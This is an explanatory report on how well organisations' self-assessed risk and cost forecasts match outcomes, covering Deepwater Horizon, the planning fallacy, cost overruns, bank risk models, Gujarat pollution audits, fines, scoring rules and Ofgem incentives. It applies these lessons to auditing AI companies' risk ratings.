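| West Hackberry oil store, Louisiana | Localised fires, with smoke and some loss of vegetation | A fire in 1978 killed a worker, burned for six days and released 72,000 barrels of oil |
| Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Pennsylvania | A radiation dose of 1,100 person-rem to the population within 50 miles after a large loss of coolant | An average estimate of 1,900 person-rem after the 1979 accident |
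| Trans-Alaska pipeline | Oil spills would kill the plants they covered | Plants regrew after two of three spills, but clean-up crews trampled the soil |
| Parcperdue gas and brine well, Louisiana | Leaks could leave the soil unable to support plants | Leaks did limited, temporary damage |

The documents badly underestimated one accident, came fairly close on another and somewhat overestimated the other two. The Three Mile Island estimate was right to within a factor of two, which is impressive, since the operators had not foreseen the sequence of failures that led to the accident. (A person-rem is a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed.)

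Hunsaker and Lee selected sites that had already had accidents, so their cases can test predictions of severity but not of likelihood. They did question the low probability that the Three Mile Island document gave for such an accident. They also found that some documents listed the right kind of accident but analysed others that never happened. A coverage score would give those documents full credit for listing it.

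### The Deepwater Horizon well

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. BP's Macondo well beneath it leaked until mid-July, and about 4.1 million barrels of oil entered the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the US agency that leased the seabed to BP and approved the drilling, had carried out four reviews, which Alexander sets out:

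| Date | Decision | Type of review | Large spills |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | Five-year national leasing programme | Full statement | Assumed 1,500 barrels from a platform or 4,600 from a pipeline |
| April 2007 | Eleven lease sales in the Gulf | Full statement | Modelled a spill of 4,600 barrels |
| October 2007 | The sale that included BP's site | Shorter assessment | Relied on the previous statement |
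| April 2009 | BP's plan to drill | Categorical exclusion | No analysis |

The actual spill was about 900 times larger than the one MMS had modelled. In its environmental impact statement on the Gulf sales, MMS estimated a greater than 99% chance of at least one spill above 10,000 barrels over 40 years, but it did not analyse the effects of such a spill.

BP's own exploration plan gave a much higher worst case of 162,000 barrels a day, more than twice the 62,000 barrels a day that officials later estimated for the start of the leak. At BP's rate, the well would have released the 4,600 barrels in MMS's model in about 40 minutes. BP also said it was equipped to handle 300,000 barrels a day, which is hard to reconcile with what happened.

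MMS staff compared BP's two figures, but neither appears in the agency's environmental reviews or decision documents, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010). The Council, a White House body that oversees these reviews, conducted the official inquiry into how MMS had assessed the well. BP's plan also said that a scenario for a blowout (an uncontrolled release from a well) was "not required", because in 2008 MMS had exempted many Gulf operations from providing one. Like OpenAI in its discussion of emotional reliance, BP had described the danger in a document that did not determine whether the project went ahead.

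The project avoided a site-specific statement through an exclusion from the 1980s, before deepwater drilling was widespread. The exclusion covered exploration plans in the central and western Gulf, except in "relatively untested deepwater" or where a company used new or unusual technology. MMS applied it to a well under almost 5,000 feet of water. By law, the agency had only 30 days to decide on a plan, which may explain why it wanted a shortcut. But as Alexander notes, it managed to write environmental assessments for exploration plans in other regions.

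Reviewing a project in stages also let each review rely on another. Courts had accepted limited analysis of oil spills when the government sold leases, reasoning that closer study would follow before anyone drilled. But at Macondo, the review just before drilling was the least detailed of the four.

The Council on Environmental Quality found that MMS had not considered a catastrophic spill reasonably foreseeable, because it relied on the history of spills in US waters. Yet MMS knew that Ixtoc I, a Mexican well in the same Gulf, had leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months after a blowout in 1979. The Council recommended that the agency analyse unlikely but catastrophic spills and reconsider its exclusions, but it did not judge whether the individual reviews were adequate. Legal Planet's *New NEPA Procedures for Offshore Drilling* (2010), a legal commentary, called the agency's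 spill analysis "cursory, over-optimistic".

A full statement might not have prevented the blowout, since these documents focus on a project's effects rather than on well engineering. But it could have given officials a reason to ask for proof that BP could handle the spill it described.

### Why a good average says little about disasters

If one project in 1,000 ends in disaster, an audit of 28 projects has a 97% chance (0.999²⁸) of including none. The UK success rate of 79% would therefore have been much the same whether developers were good or bad at foreseeing disasters.

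Experience in the industry can be just as uninformative. An MMS assessment from 2000 noted that there had been no major blowouts in the deep waters of the Gulf, where companies had started 901 wells between 1971 and 1995. If each well has a probability p of a major blowout, and the wells are independent, then

chance of no major blowout in n wells = (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of a clean record over 901 wells is 80% if the risk is one in 4,000 per well, and 98% if the risk is ten times lower. The clean record is therefore only weak evidence for the lower risk over the higher one, and at the usual 95% confidence level it is compatible with a risk as high as one in 300.

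Averages also count every prediction equally. One statement in Culhane's sample, for a housing development near a firing range in Virginia, said there was "no possibility" of bullets overshooting the range. In April 1983, military police sprayed several houses and gardens with a few dozen stray bullets. The audit counts this as one of 239 predictions, with the same weight as the forecast about tankers. If a statement correctly predicts 99 things about noise and traffic but misses an explosion, it scores 99%, even though it may have missed most of the harm.

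### Applying the method to AI systems

Researchers could copy the design of these audits fairly easily. Culhane and the UK researchers started from predictions, while the studies of company filings and model cards relied on lists of incidents. Someone with access to a set of data protection impact assessments could extract every prediction, try to check it, and report how many were right, wrong and uncheckable. Snap's prediction that people would be more tentative about sharing sensitive information with My AI than with a search service could be tested with a sample of conversations and searches, but its "medium" rating for inappropriate content would be uncheckable.

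Monitoring is harder to copy for AI systems. A researcher can visit a reservoir ten years later and measure the oxygen, or ask a public agency for its readings. Conversations with a chatbot are usually visible only to the user and the company, and the company may delete them. AI companies could collect much better data than the highway and dam builders of the 1970s could, but outsiders would need the companies' permission to see it.

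AI systems also change faster than most of the projects in these audits. A dam is still recognisably the same after ten years, but a given version of a chatbot may no longer exist when an auditor checks the predictions about it.

When many people use an AI system, forecasts of some rare harms become easier to check. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week, that is about 500 cases every week, enough to check a forecast within a month if someone is looking for them. Offshore drilling never produced that much data on blowouts. But a harm that might happen once in a model's lifetime, such as a biological attack, is as hard to forecast from past experience as the Macondo spill was.

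## Cost forecasts and bank risk models: telling optimism from strategy

Culhane's audit found that public works often brought smaller economic benefits than agencies had forecast, but it couldn't show whether the forecasters believed their figures. An organisation that underrates its AI system's risk may be optimistic, or it may be hiding what it knows. Information about past failures might help an optimist, but someone who already knows the rating is wrong needs a reason to be honest, such as a penalty or an independent check. Psychologists have studied optimism in people with little reason to lie, while economists have studied builders and banks, which can gain a lot from a low estimate of cost or risk.

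### Why sincere people expect too few problems

The planning fallacy is the belief that your own project will go to plan, even though you know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their theses. The students gave a best estimate, a date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could. They took 55.5 days on average:

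| Forecast | Average prediction | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 49% |

The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real delay was longer. About half of the students missed even their worst-case date.

In another of their studies, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for getting it done, 7% were about past experience and 3% were about what might go wrong. When the students explained why earlier work had been late, they tended to blame temporary, one-off causes, which made the delay seem irrelevant to the next task. They were less forgiving when explaining an acquaintance's delay.

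The researchers then tried to remove the bias. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The computer recorded when each student finished.

| What students did before predicting | Predicted | Actual | Finished by their own prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29% |
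| Recalled when they usually finish such work | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38% |
| Recalled this and described how the new task could go the same way | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60% |

Remembering past experience did little by itself to reduce the students' average bias. The bias disappeared only when they also had to connect that experience to the new task. Even then, individual predictions were off by about two days, much as in the other groups, but some were now too early and others too late.

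The thesis forecasts were still informative, because students who predicted a later date tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. The forecasts had good discrimination but poor calibration. An AI developer with similar optimism could rank its products correctly from safest to most dangerous while underestimating the risk of all of them. Strategic underrating could distort the ranking more, because the makers of the most dangerous products may have the most to gain from a low rating.

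### Cost estimates for 258 transport projects

Unlike a student, a railway promoter may win funding by giving a low cost estimate. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared actual construction costs with the estimates available when the authorities decided to build, adjusting for inflation. It covered 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion in total. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects.

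| Type of project | Projects | Average cost above estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% |
| Roads | 167 | 20% |
| All | 258 | 28% |

The researchers used every project with reliable data, so the sample was not random. They think the sample understates the problem, because managers of badly run projects have a reason to withhold their figures.

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors concluded, mainly by elimination, that lying best explained the low cost estimates. Most estimates were too low and showed no sign of improving over 70 years, whereas honest technical mistakes should produce overestimates about as often as underestimates and should shrink as methods improve. The researchers also rejected sincere optimism as the main cause, because they thought it unlikely that a whole profession would fail to learn from its mistakes for decades. The remaining explanation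 was self-interest, since projects compete for limited funds, a low estimate helps to win them, and forecasters rarely suffer for being wrong.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues also had some direct evidence of lying. The planning scholar Martin Wachs had interviewed people who worked on US transit forecasts, and many told him they had to "cook" the numbers to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered the forecast costs and raised the forecast passenger numbers for a local politician who wanted the project to go ahead. Wachs's sample was small, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues said they had not conclusively proved that lying was the main cause.

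Their argument against optimism as an explanation is the weakest part of their case. Students surveyed by Buehler and colleagues said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than expected, so people can know their own record and still not learn from it. Buehler and colleagues also cite a study of professional engineers who consistently underestimated how long power station overhauls would take. Flyvbjerg later gave optimism a larger role. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) blames both psychological and political bias, and calls delusion and deception "complementary rather than alternative explanations".

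### How unbiased estimates can still produce overruns

More basically, the claim that honest errors should balance out ignores how projects are chosen. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that overruns can appear even if nobody is dishonest or optimistic, because authorities tend to build the projects that look cheapest.

For example, ten proposed roads might each have a true cost of €100 million. The engineers are honest but imprecise, and estimate five of them at €80 million and five at €120 million, so the average estimate is correct. The government builds the five with the lower estimates, and each one costs 25% more than its estimate. Nobody finds out that the other five estimates were too high, because those roads are never built.

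Eliasson and Fosgerau prove this more generally. If X is a project's actual payoff and Y is the forecast, then

average of (Y − X) over all candidates = 0

average of (Y − X) over the projects chosen > 0

whenever a better forecast makes a project more likely to go ahead. The bias gets worse as the competition gets tougher.

To see how large the effect could be, they ran simulations using 461 candidate projects for Sweden's national transport plan. They added random errors to the costs and benefits and picked the 100 projects with the best estimated ratio of benefits to costs. The chosen projects cost about 15% more than estimated when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and about 30% more when it was 50%. The overruns in Flyvbjerg's sample had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, so selection might account for a large part of his 28% average. The comparison is rough because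 governments also choose projects for political reasons, which weakens the effect.

Eliasson and Fosgerau say they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion. They accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception, but an average overrun can't show how much of it there is.

The same problem would affect a study of AI self-ratings. If a company assesses 20 possible products and launches the five with the lowest estimated risk, those five will probably turn out riskier than estimated, even if its assessors were unbiased. A regulator who sees only the launched products could mistake this for optimism or dishonesty. It would help if independent assessors also rated the cancelled products, because the company's assessors, if unbiased, should have overestimated the risk of some of them.

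### Scope changes and the choice of baseline

Critics such as Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui think Flyvbjerg's measurements are misleading. They argue that costs overrun largely because projects are complex and change, and that error and lying are not the only possible explanations. They would measure overruns from the budget at the time of contracting, which comes later and is usually more accurate. A later paper, *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019), argues that support for the planning fallacy as an explanation of overruns rests on "methodological artifacts".

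The Los Angeles Blue Line, a light rail project, illustrates the disagreement about scope. Its builders added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences that were not in the original estimate, so critics say it is unfair to compare that estimate with the final cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that promoters often leave out safety and environmental work to improve a project's chance of approval, even though they will have to include it later. Either side could be right about a given project, depending on whether the planners could have expected the additions.

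Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that the right baseline depends on the question. Measuring from the budget at contracting can show how well a builder performed, but not whether politicians had accurate figures when they approved the project. They also point out that one of Love's own studies, which measured from contracting, found overruns in 55 of 58 Australian projects.

The size of a cost overrun can depend heavily on which estimate is used as the baseline. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish projects through four national plans. Estimates rose by an average of 28% when projects moved from early to late planning between one plan and the next, but final costs were only about 7% above the estimate at the formal go-ahead. The government rarely drops a project once it is in the plan, so the real decision often comes before the go-ahead, when the estimates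 are much worse. Measuring from the go-ahead therefore makes the forecasts look better than the ones often used for the real decision. Most projects had modest increases or none, and a minority with very large increases raised the average.

Eliasson blames this early commitment for many of the problems. If the government won't reconsider a project when its cost rises, people who want the project have a reason to give a low estimate at first. That is also a reason to judge an AI developer's self-rating by the version that existed when the company became committed to launching. Snap's fifth assessment of My AI, for example, was thorough but came long after the launch.

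### German banks and the loans they rated themselves

Banks are easier to study than builders because they make thousands of similar predictions, and each one comes with a number. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Capital is expensive for the bank, so it would usually prefer to hold less. The requirement for a loan is roughly

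required capital = size of loan × risk weight × required ratio

With a required ratio of 8%, a bank must hold €80,000 of capital against a €1 million loan if the loan's risk weight is 100%, and €40,000 if the weight is 50%. The older rules gave every corporate loan a weight of 100%. Since 2007, the international Basel II rules have let banks use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower will default, and a lower estimate reduces the risk weight. Supervisors approve the models, but a large bank may have more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters.

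In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) studied how this worked in Germany. Banks moved to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, a bank's capital requirements therefore depended on its own risk estimates for some loans but not for others, although it estimated default probabilities for both.

This allowed an unusually good comparison, because two banks might lend to the same company with one loan under the new system and the other not yet moved to it. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year, so their estimates should have been similar. But the estimates were systematically lower where a low estimate reduced the capital a bank had to hold.

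Under the new system, banks' estimated default probabilities were also 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rate. For 1,000 loans with a stated default probability of 1%, that would mean 15 to 20 defaults instead of 10. The gap appeared in every year up to 2012, in both a downturn and a recovery, so it was not just a failure to foresee the financial crisis.

The interest rates suggest that the banks knew their reported risk was too low. Banks normally charge more when they think a borrower is riskier, so a sincerely optimistic bank should have charged less for loans it considered safer. Instead, loans under the new system had lower reported risk but higher interest rates, and the rates predicted which loans would go bad better than the official estimates did.

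The higher rates could have other causes, such as a bank's market power over some customers. To address this, Behn and colleagues used the formula that turns default probabilities into risk weights. Under this formula, a slightly lower probability saves much more capital on a loan that already looks safe than on one that looks risky. The underestimates were largest on the safe-looking loans, where they saved the most capital. They were also larger under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. Market power alone would not obviously produce either pattern.

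The published version of the study, *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022), adds that banks underreported more when they gained more from it. The study is strong evidence of strategy, although the people who set interest rates and those who build risk models may work in different departments, so a bank can act on one estimate and report another without any employee lying.

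### Trading losses and shared borrowers

Banks also estimate the risk of the securities they trade. A bank might report a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. If that estimate is accurate, the bank should exceed the loss on two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. The chance of exceeding it on ten or more days would be only about 1 in 4,000, assuming the days are independent. A year is therefore enough to reveal a badly wrong estimate, whereas an AI company's "medium" risk rating may never be testable.

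Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that when a bank's capital fell, it breached its self-reported risk levels substantially more often in the following quarter. In their early draft (2014), a fall of one standard deviation in capital was followed by three times as many breaches. A bank short of capital has more to gain from reporting low risk, because this reduces the capital it must hold.

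A possible innocent explanation is that turbulent markets reduce a bank's capital and also make its next losses larger than a model based on calmer months would predict. To rule this out, Begley and colleagues used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly for reasons unrelated to the markets. Banks' behaviour around this point supported the link between underreporting and saving capital.

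Banks underreported risk especially often when the whole financial system was under stress. According to the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), their risk measures were least informative "when accurate risk measurement is most important". This is worrying for any self-rating. An AI company that is running out of money or racing a rival to launch may have the strongest reason to underrate a product's risk just when it is also cutting back on testing.

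Another way to detect strategy is to compare how several banks assess the same borrower. Large companies often borrow from a syndicate, a group of banks that share one loan. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that, within a syndicate, banks with less capital reported lower risk. The pattern held after they accounted for lasting differences between banks, such as some always using more generous models. In an earlier version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, they found that average default probability differed by up to one percentage point between banks' portfolios.

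The effect was larger for loans that were big, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. This is consistent with banks understating risk where they have the most to gain and are least likely to be caught. It is slightly at odds with the German finding that safe-looking loans had the largest underestimates, but a risky loan leaves more room to lower the estimate, so the same motive could produce both results.

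Low-capital banks' risk estimates also explained loan prices less well. A bank that subtracted the same amount from every estimate would still rank its borrowers correctly. The weaker link with prices suggests that these banks' estimates contained less information, so a regulator couldn't correct them by adding a fixed amount to each one.

### Three ways to separate the causes

The bank studies rely on three comparisons, and each can mislead if you use it alone.

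| Test | Sincere optimism | Strategic underrating | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does underrating grow with the reward? | Little or no link | Largest where a low rating saves most | Wishful thinking can also grow with the stakes |
| Does private behaviour match the rating? | The rater acts as if the risk is low | The rater acts as if the risk is higher than stated | Behaviour may have another cause, such as market power |
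| Do raters with different stakes disagree about the same object? | Disagreement is unrelated to reward | Those with more to gain give lower ratings | Raters may have different information |

The reward test gives the least conclusive evidence of what someone believes. Buehler and colleagues suggest that people are most inclined to dismiss their past failures when they dislike what those failures imply. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch may therefore come to believe sincerely that the product is safe. A regulator can still learn from the test that changing the reward should help, which may matter more than knowing whether the manager is lying.

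Private behaviour is better evidence of belief, but it can't confirm that a rating is sincere. If a company rates a product low-risk and secretly prepares for disaster, it probably doesn't believe the rating. A company that takes no precautions may believe its low rating, or it may know about the danger and not care.

In the last of their studies, Buehler and colleagues found that observers overestimated how long other people would take to finish tasks. So an independent assessor may rate a system as riskier than its developer does even if the developer is honest, and the assessor won't always be right. Plosser and Santos avoided this problem by comparing the ratings that lenders with different amounts of capital gave to a borrower they shared.

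### Running the tests on AI systems

These tests have a big advantage for AI, where incident records are so incomplete, because they compare ratings with rewards, private behaviour or other ratings and don't require knowing how much harm followed. It is unclear whether anyone has run such tests on AI self-ratings. Allmendinger and colleagues and Rao and colleagues collected thousands of companies' and developers' risk statements but did not test them this way.

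Canada's impact assessments would suit the reward test, because the 15% deduction for precautions lowers a project's impact level only if its raw score is a little above a boundary. If such projects qualified for the deduction much more often than projects further from a boundary, that would suggest departments were responding to the reward. They might be exaggerating their precautions or actually adding them, so a researcher would have to check whether the precautions existed. Departments had published far too few assessments for this test by August 2024, but a few hundred might be enough to detect a large effect.

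For AI companies, the useful ratings are those where a higher rating would burden the company. OpenAI gave up nothing by rating GPT-4o "borderline medium" for persuasion. The boundary between "medium" and "high" would be more informative, because a "high" rating would have required safeguards before release. To see whether borderline models usually get the lower rating, researchers would need the underlying test results for many models, including unpublished results. Anthropic did accept burdensome protections for Claude Opus 4 without being certain that the model needed them, which is some evidence that it wasn't strategically underrating that model. But a company can also benefit from a reputation for caution, or from customers thinking that its model is powerful.

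AI companies put a price on risk when they buy insurance, set aside money for legal claims, limit their liability in contracts and decide how many people should monitor a product, though none of these is an exact equivalent of an interest rate. If a company told a regulator that its hiring tool posed little risk while paying an unusually high premium to insure it against discrimination claims, the regulator should ask why. The comparison would have to account for the number of users, since a safe product with 100 million users may still need a lot of insurance.

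Most of this information is private, so regulators and courts are better placed than researchers to run the test. Notes from Snap's February 2023 meetings, for example, could help show whether staff really had agreed on a "medium" risk for teenagers before they wrote "high". In the ArriveCAN case, the border agency knew about mistaken quarantine notifications before the faulty update, but the Public Health Agency had written the risk assessment months earlier. The mismatch between what the border agency knew and the rating is better evidence that nobody updated the rating than that anyone lied.

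For the remaining test, researchers need several organisations to rate the same system. For instance, many hospitals might use the same software to write up consultations, and each might write its own data protection impact assessment. Some would do this before choosing a supplier, and others after signing a contract, when a high risk rating would be much more awkward. If hospitals that had already signed consistently gave lower ratings to the same version, used in the same way, that would be evidence that commitment affects the rating. In the UK, researchers could request these documents from public hospitals under freedom of information law, although the hospitals might withhold parts.

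The hospitals' ratings would probably be words rather than probabilities, and one hospital's "medium" may be another's "low". Researchers could ask each hospital to also rate a few fictional systems, to find out how it uses the scale. They would also have to check whether hospitals had pasted in the supplier's own assessment, because ten copies of it are only one opinion.

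## Rules that make a self-rating more informative

Regulators have tried to correct both deliberate underrating and sincere optimism, mostly outside AI. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the strongest experiment, which changed how pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat got their work and their pay.

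### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports the readings. Originally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

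The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions and lasted two years. The researchers randomly put about half of the plants under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, and nothing from the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
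- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but 59% exceeded it in repeat measurements. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

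| Late in the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between reported and measured compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came mainly from the incentives rather than from a change of auditors.

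The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, puts the cut at 28%. A few plants with extreme readings account for part of the drop, and capping those readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. A bad report was a real threat, since the regulator had cut off utilities at about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment.

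Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, they couldn't measure the effect of each one. Auditors under the new system reported sharply more pollution when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise the bonuses. They also found tentative evidence that auditors whose work had recently been rechecked became more accurate at plants under the old system.

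In 2015, Gujarat introduced software that randomly assigns auditors across the state, according to J-PAL. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment, but left how audit fees are paid to later guidelines. If plants pay their auditors directly, the national scheme will lack one of the four changes in the experiment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary, argues that gaps in transparency and the allocation of authority could also weaken the auditors' credibility.

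### From paid auditors to self-raters

The experiment tested outsiders whose main conflict of interest was that they wanted the plant to hire them again. Random assignment and central pay remove that conflict, but they can't remove a developer's interest in its own product. These two rules would be useful for outside reviewers of AI systems, because Canadian departments and companies such as Anthropic currently choose their own.

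Surprise rechecks and rewards for accuracy could apply to self-raters too, but the rechecks in Gujarat measured something with a right answer, and a risk rating may not have one. Two teams that sample the same chimney within a couple of weeks should get similar readings, but two careful assessors could disagree about whether a chatbot's risk is "medium".

A regulator could instead recheck the facts behind a rating. A Canadian department earns points for saying that people can override its model, so an inspector could watch an officer try to override a decision. In ArriveCAN's case, this test would have shown that officers couldn't see a false quarantine order. In the EU, an authority could pick exempted systems at random from the register and open each one to see whether it ranks people.

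### How large a fine has to be

A company that cares only about money will rate honestly if the expected fine for underrating exceeds what it saves:

chance of a fine × size of the fine > saving from the low rating

If underrating a system saves a company €50,000 and the fine is €500,000, an honest rating is cheaper on average only when the chance of a fine is above 10%. The threshold drops to 9.1% if a company that gets caught also has to carry out the duties it avoided.

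A 10% chance of a fine is hard to reach because the authority has to check the system, notice the underrating and successfully fine the company. Suppose it checks 20% of systems, as in Gujarat, notices half of the underratings it checks, and successfully fines 80% of the companies responsible. The overall chance is then 8%, so the expected fine is €40,000 and underrating is still profitable. Fines would have to be much larger if the authority investigated only after incidents instead of checking at random. For a system with a 1% chance of an incident, the fine would have to exceed €5 million even if every investigation succeeded.

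Larger fines also have little effect on a company that can't pay them. A start-up with €200,000 can lose only that much, so it has a financial reason to be honest only if the chance of a fine is above 25%. A regulator has to check such companies more often or punish them in some other way, such as by stopping sales.

If every incorrect low rating led to a fine, companies could protect themselves by rating everything high, and the ratings would no longer separate dangerous systems from safe ones. The EU AI Act reduces this risk by reserving its specific fine for low ratings given deliberately to avoid the Act's requirements, but having to prove motive makes a fine less likely.

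Deterrence has much less effect on an optimistic company, because it expects to pass any check. A possible fine might persuade it to spend another week on its assessment, but the extra week will help only if the company looks for evidence that it could be wrong.

### Paying for inaccurate probabilities

To impose a fine, an authority has to show that a rating was wrong when the company made it. Under a scoring rule, it would only need to know what the company predicted and what happened. A common version sets

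penalty = S × (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if an incident occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and S is an amount of money that the regulator chooses. If a company believes the probability is b but states p, it can expect to pay

average penalty = S × [b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p²] = S × (p − b)² + S × b(1 − b)

The last term doesn't depend on what the company states. The term before it is zero when p equals b and positive otherwise, so the company's average penalty is lowest when it states what it believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

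For example, a company might believe that its product has a 10% chance of an incident but state 5% to stay below a threshold and save €50,000. The gap is 0.05, so understating the risk costs an extra 0.0025 × S on average. To outweigh the saving, S has to be more than €20 million. At exactly €20 million, the company would face these penalties:

| What happens | States 10% | States 5% |
|---|---|---|
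| Incident (10% chance) | €16.2 million | €18.05 million |
| No incident (90% chance) | €200,000 | €50,000 |
| Average | €1.8 million | €1.85 million |

To remove a €50,000 temptation, the regulator would have to charge a company €16 million after an incident. It could refund a fixed €1.8 million to every company without changing the incentive, but a company that had an incident would still owe more than €14 million.

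The rule can even reward small firms for understating their risk. If a company has only €1 million to lose, an incident costs it €1 million whatever risk it stated. Its average penalty is then €280,000 if it states 10% and €145,000 if it states 5%. Stating 5% therefore saves it €135,000, on top of the €50,000 it saves by avoiding the duties.

Rare harms need far larger penalties. If a company believes the chance of a disaster is one in 1,000 but states one in 10,000, S has to be about €62 billion to outweigh the same saving. Another proper rule bases the penalty on the logarithm of the probability the company gave to the actual outcome, which penalizes confident mistakes about rare events more heavily. But under that rule, even an honest company would owe about €246 million after a disaster.

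The rule also does little to deter small lies near a threshold. A company that believes its risk is 5.5% but states 5% is off by only half a percentage point, so S would have to be €2 billion to deter the lie. One such lie matters little, but a regulator should expect many companies to state exactly 5%.

Scoring rules suit harms that happen often. Suppose a company sells the same tool to 400 hospitals, and each hospital independently has a 10% chance of an incident. The regulator could set S at only €50,000 per hospital. An honest company would still pay about €1.8 million in total. Most of that would come from about 40 penalties of €40,500 each, so no single incident would ruin it.

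Scoring rules can't work with Canada's impact levels or the EU's risk classes, since neither includes a probability. They also depend on complete incident records, and a company that has to pay for each incident has a reason to hide incidents.

### Ofgem's menu for network companies

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, used a related idea to get honest cost forecasts from the companies that run electricity and gas networks. These companies are monopolies, so Ofgem decides in advance how much each may spend over several years. A company that spends less than its allowance keeps part of the difference, so it has a reason to exaggerate its forecast.

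Ofgem's remedy was the Information Quality Incentive, in effect a menu from which each company chose by submitting a forecast. In *British Gas Trading Limited*, a ruling on an appeal against Ofgem's settlement for electricity distribution, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority explains how the menu worked. Ofgem made its own estimate of efficient costs and compared the company's forecast with it. The result determined three things:

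- the allowance, which gave Ofgem's estimate a weight of 75% and the company's forecast 25%
- the share of any underspend or overspend that the company kept or bore, which was larger for companies with low forecasts
- a reward or penalty at the start, which was better for low forecasts

The following table, in pounds per £100 of Ofgem's estimate, shows the results for a company that expects to spend £100 and does so:

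| Forecast submitted | Gain or loss against the allowance | Reward or penalty at the start | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 110 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 120 | 2.5 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| 130 | 3.4 | −3.9 | −0.6 |

If the company forecasts £130, it gets an allowance of £107.50, underspends by £7.50 and keeps 45% of that, or about £3.40. The starting penalty more than cancels this gain. Without the penalty, the company would earn most by exaggerating as much as possible. A company that expects to spend £115 also does best by saying so. It still loses £6.70, but it would lose more with any other forecast. The loss from a false forecast grows roughly with the square of the error, as it does under the scoring rule.

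Small exaggerations were therefore cheap. Forecasting £110 instead of £100 cost the company only about 20p. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), a review of the menu's record, gives the example of a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million. The inflated forecast reduced its reward by only £0.3 million, from £12.4 million to £12.1 million. A manager who expected a high forecast to influence Ofgem's own estimate could easily decide the risk was worth taking.

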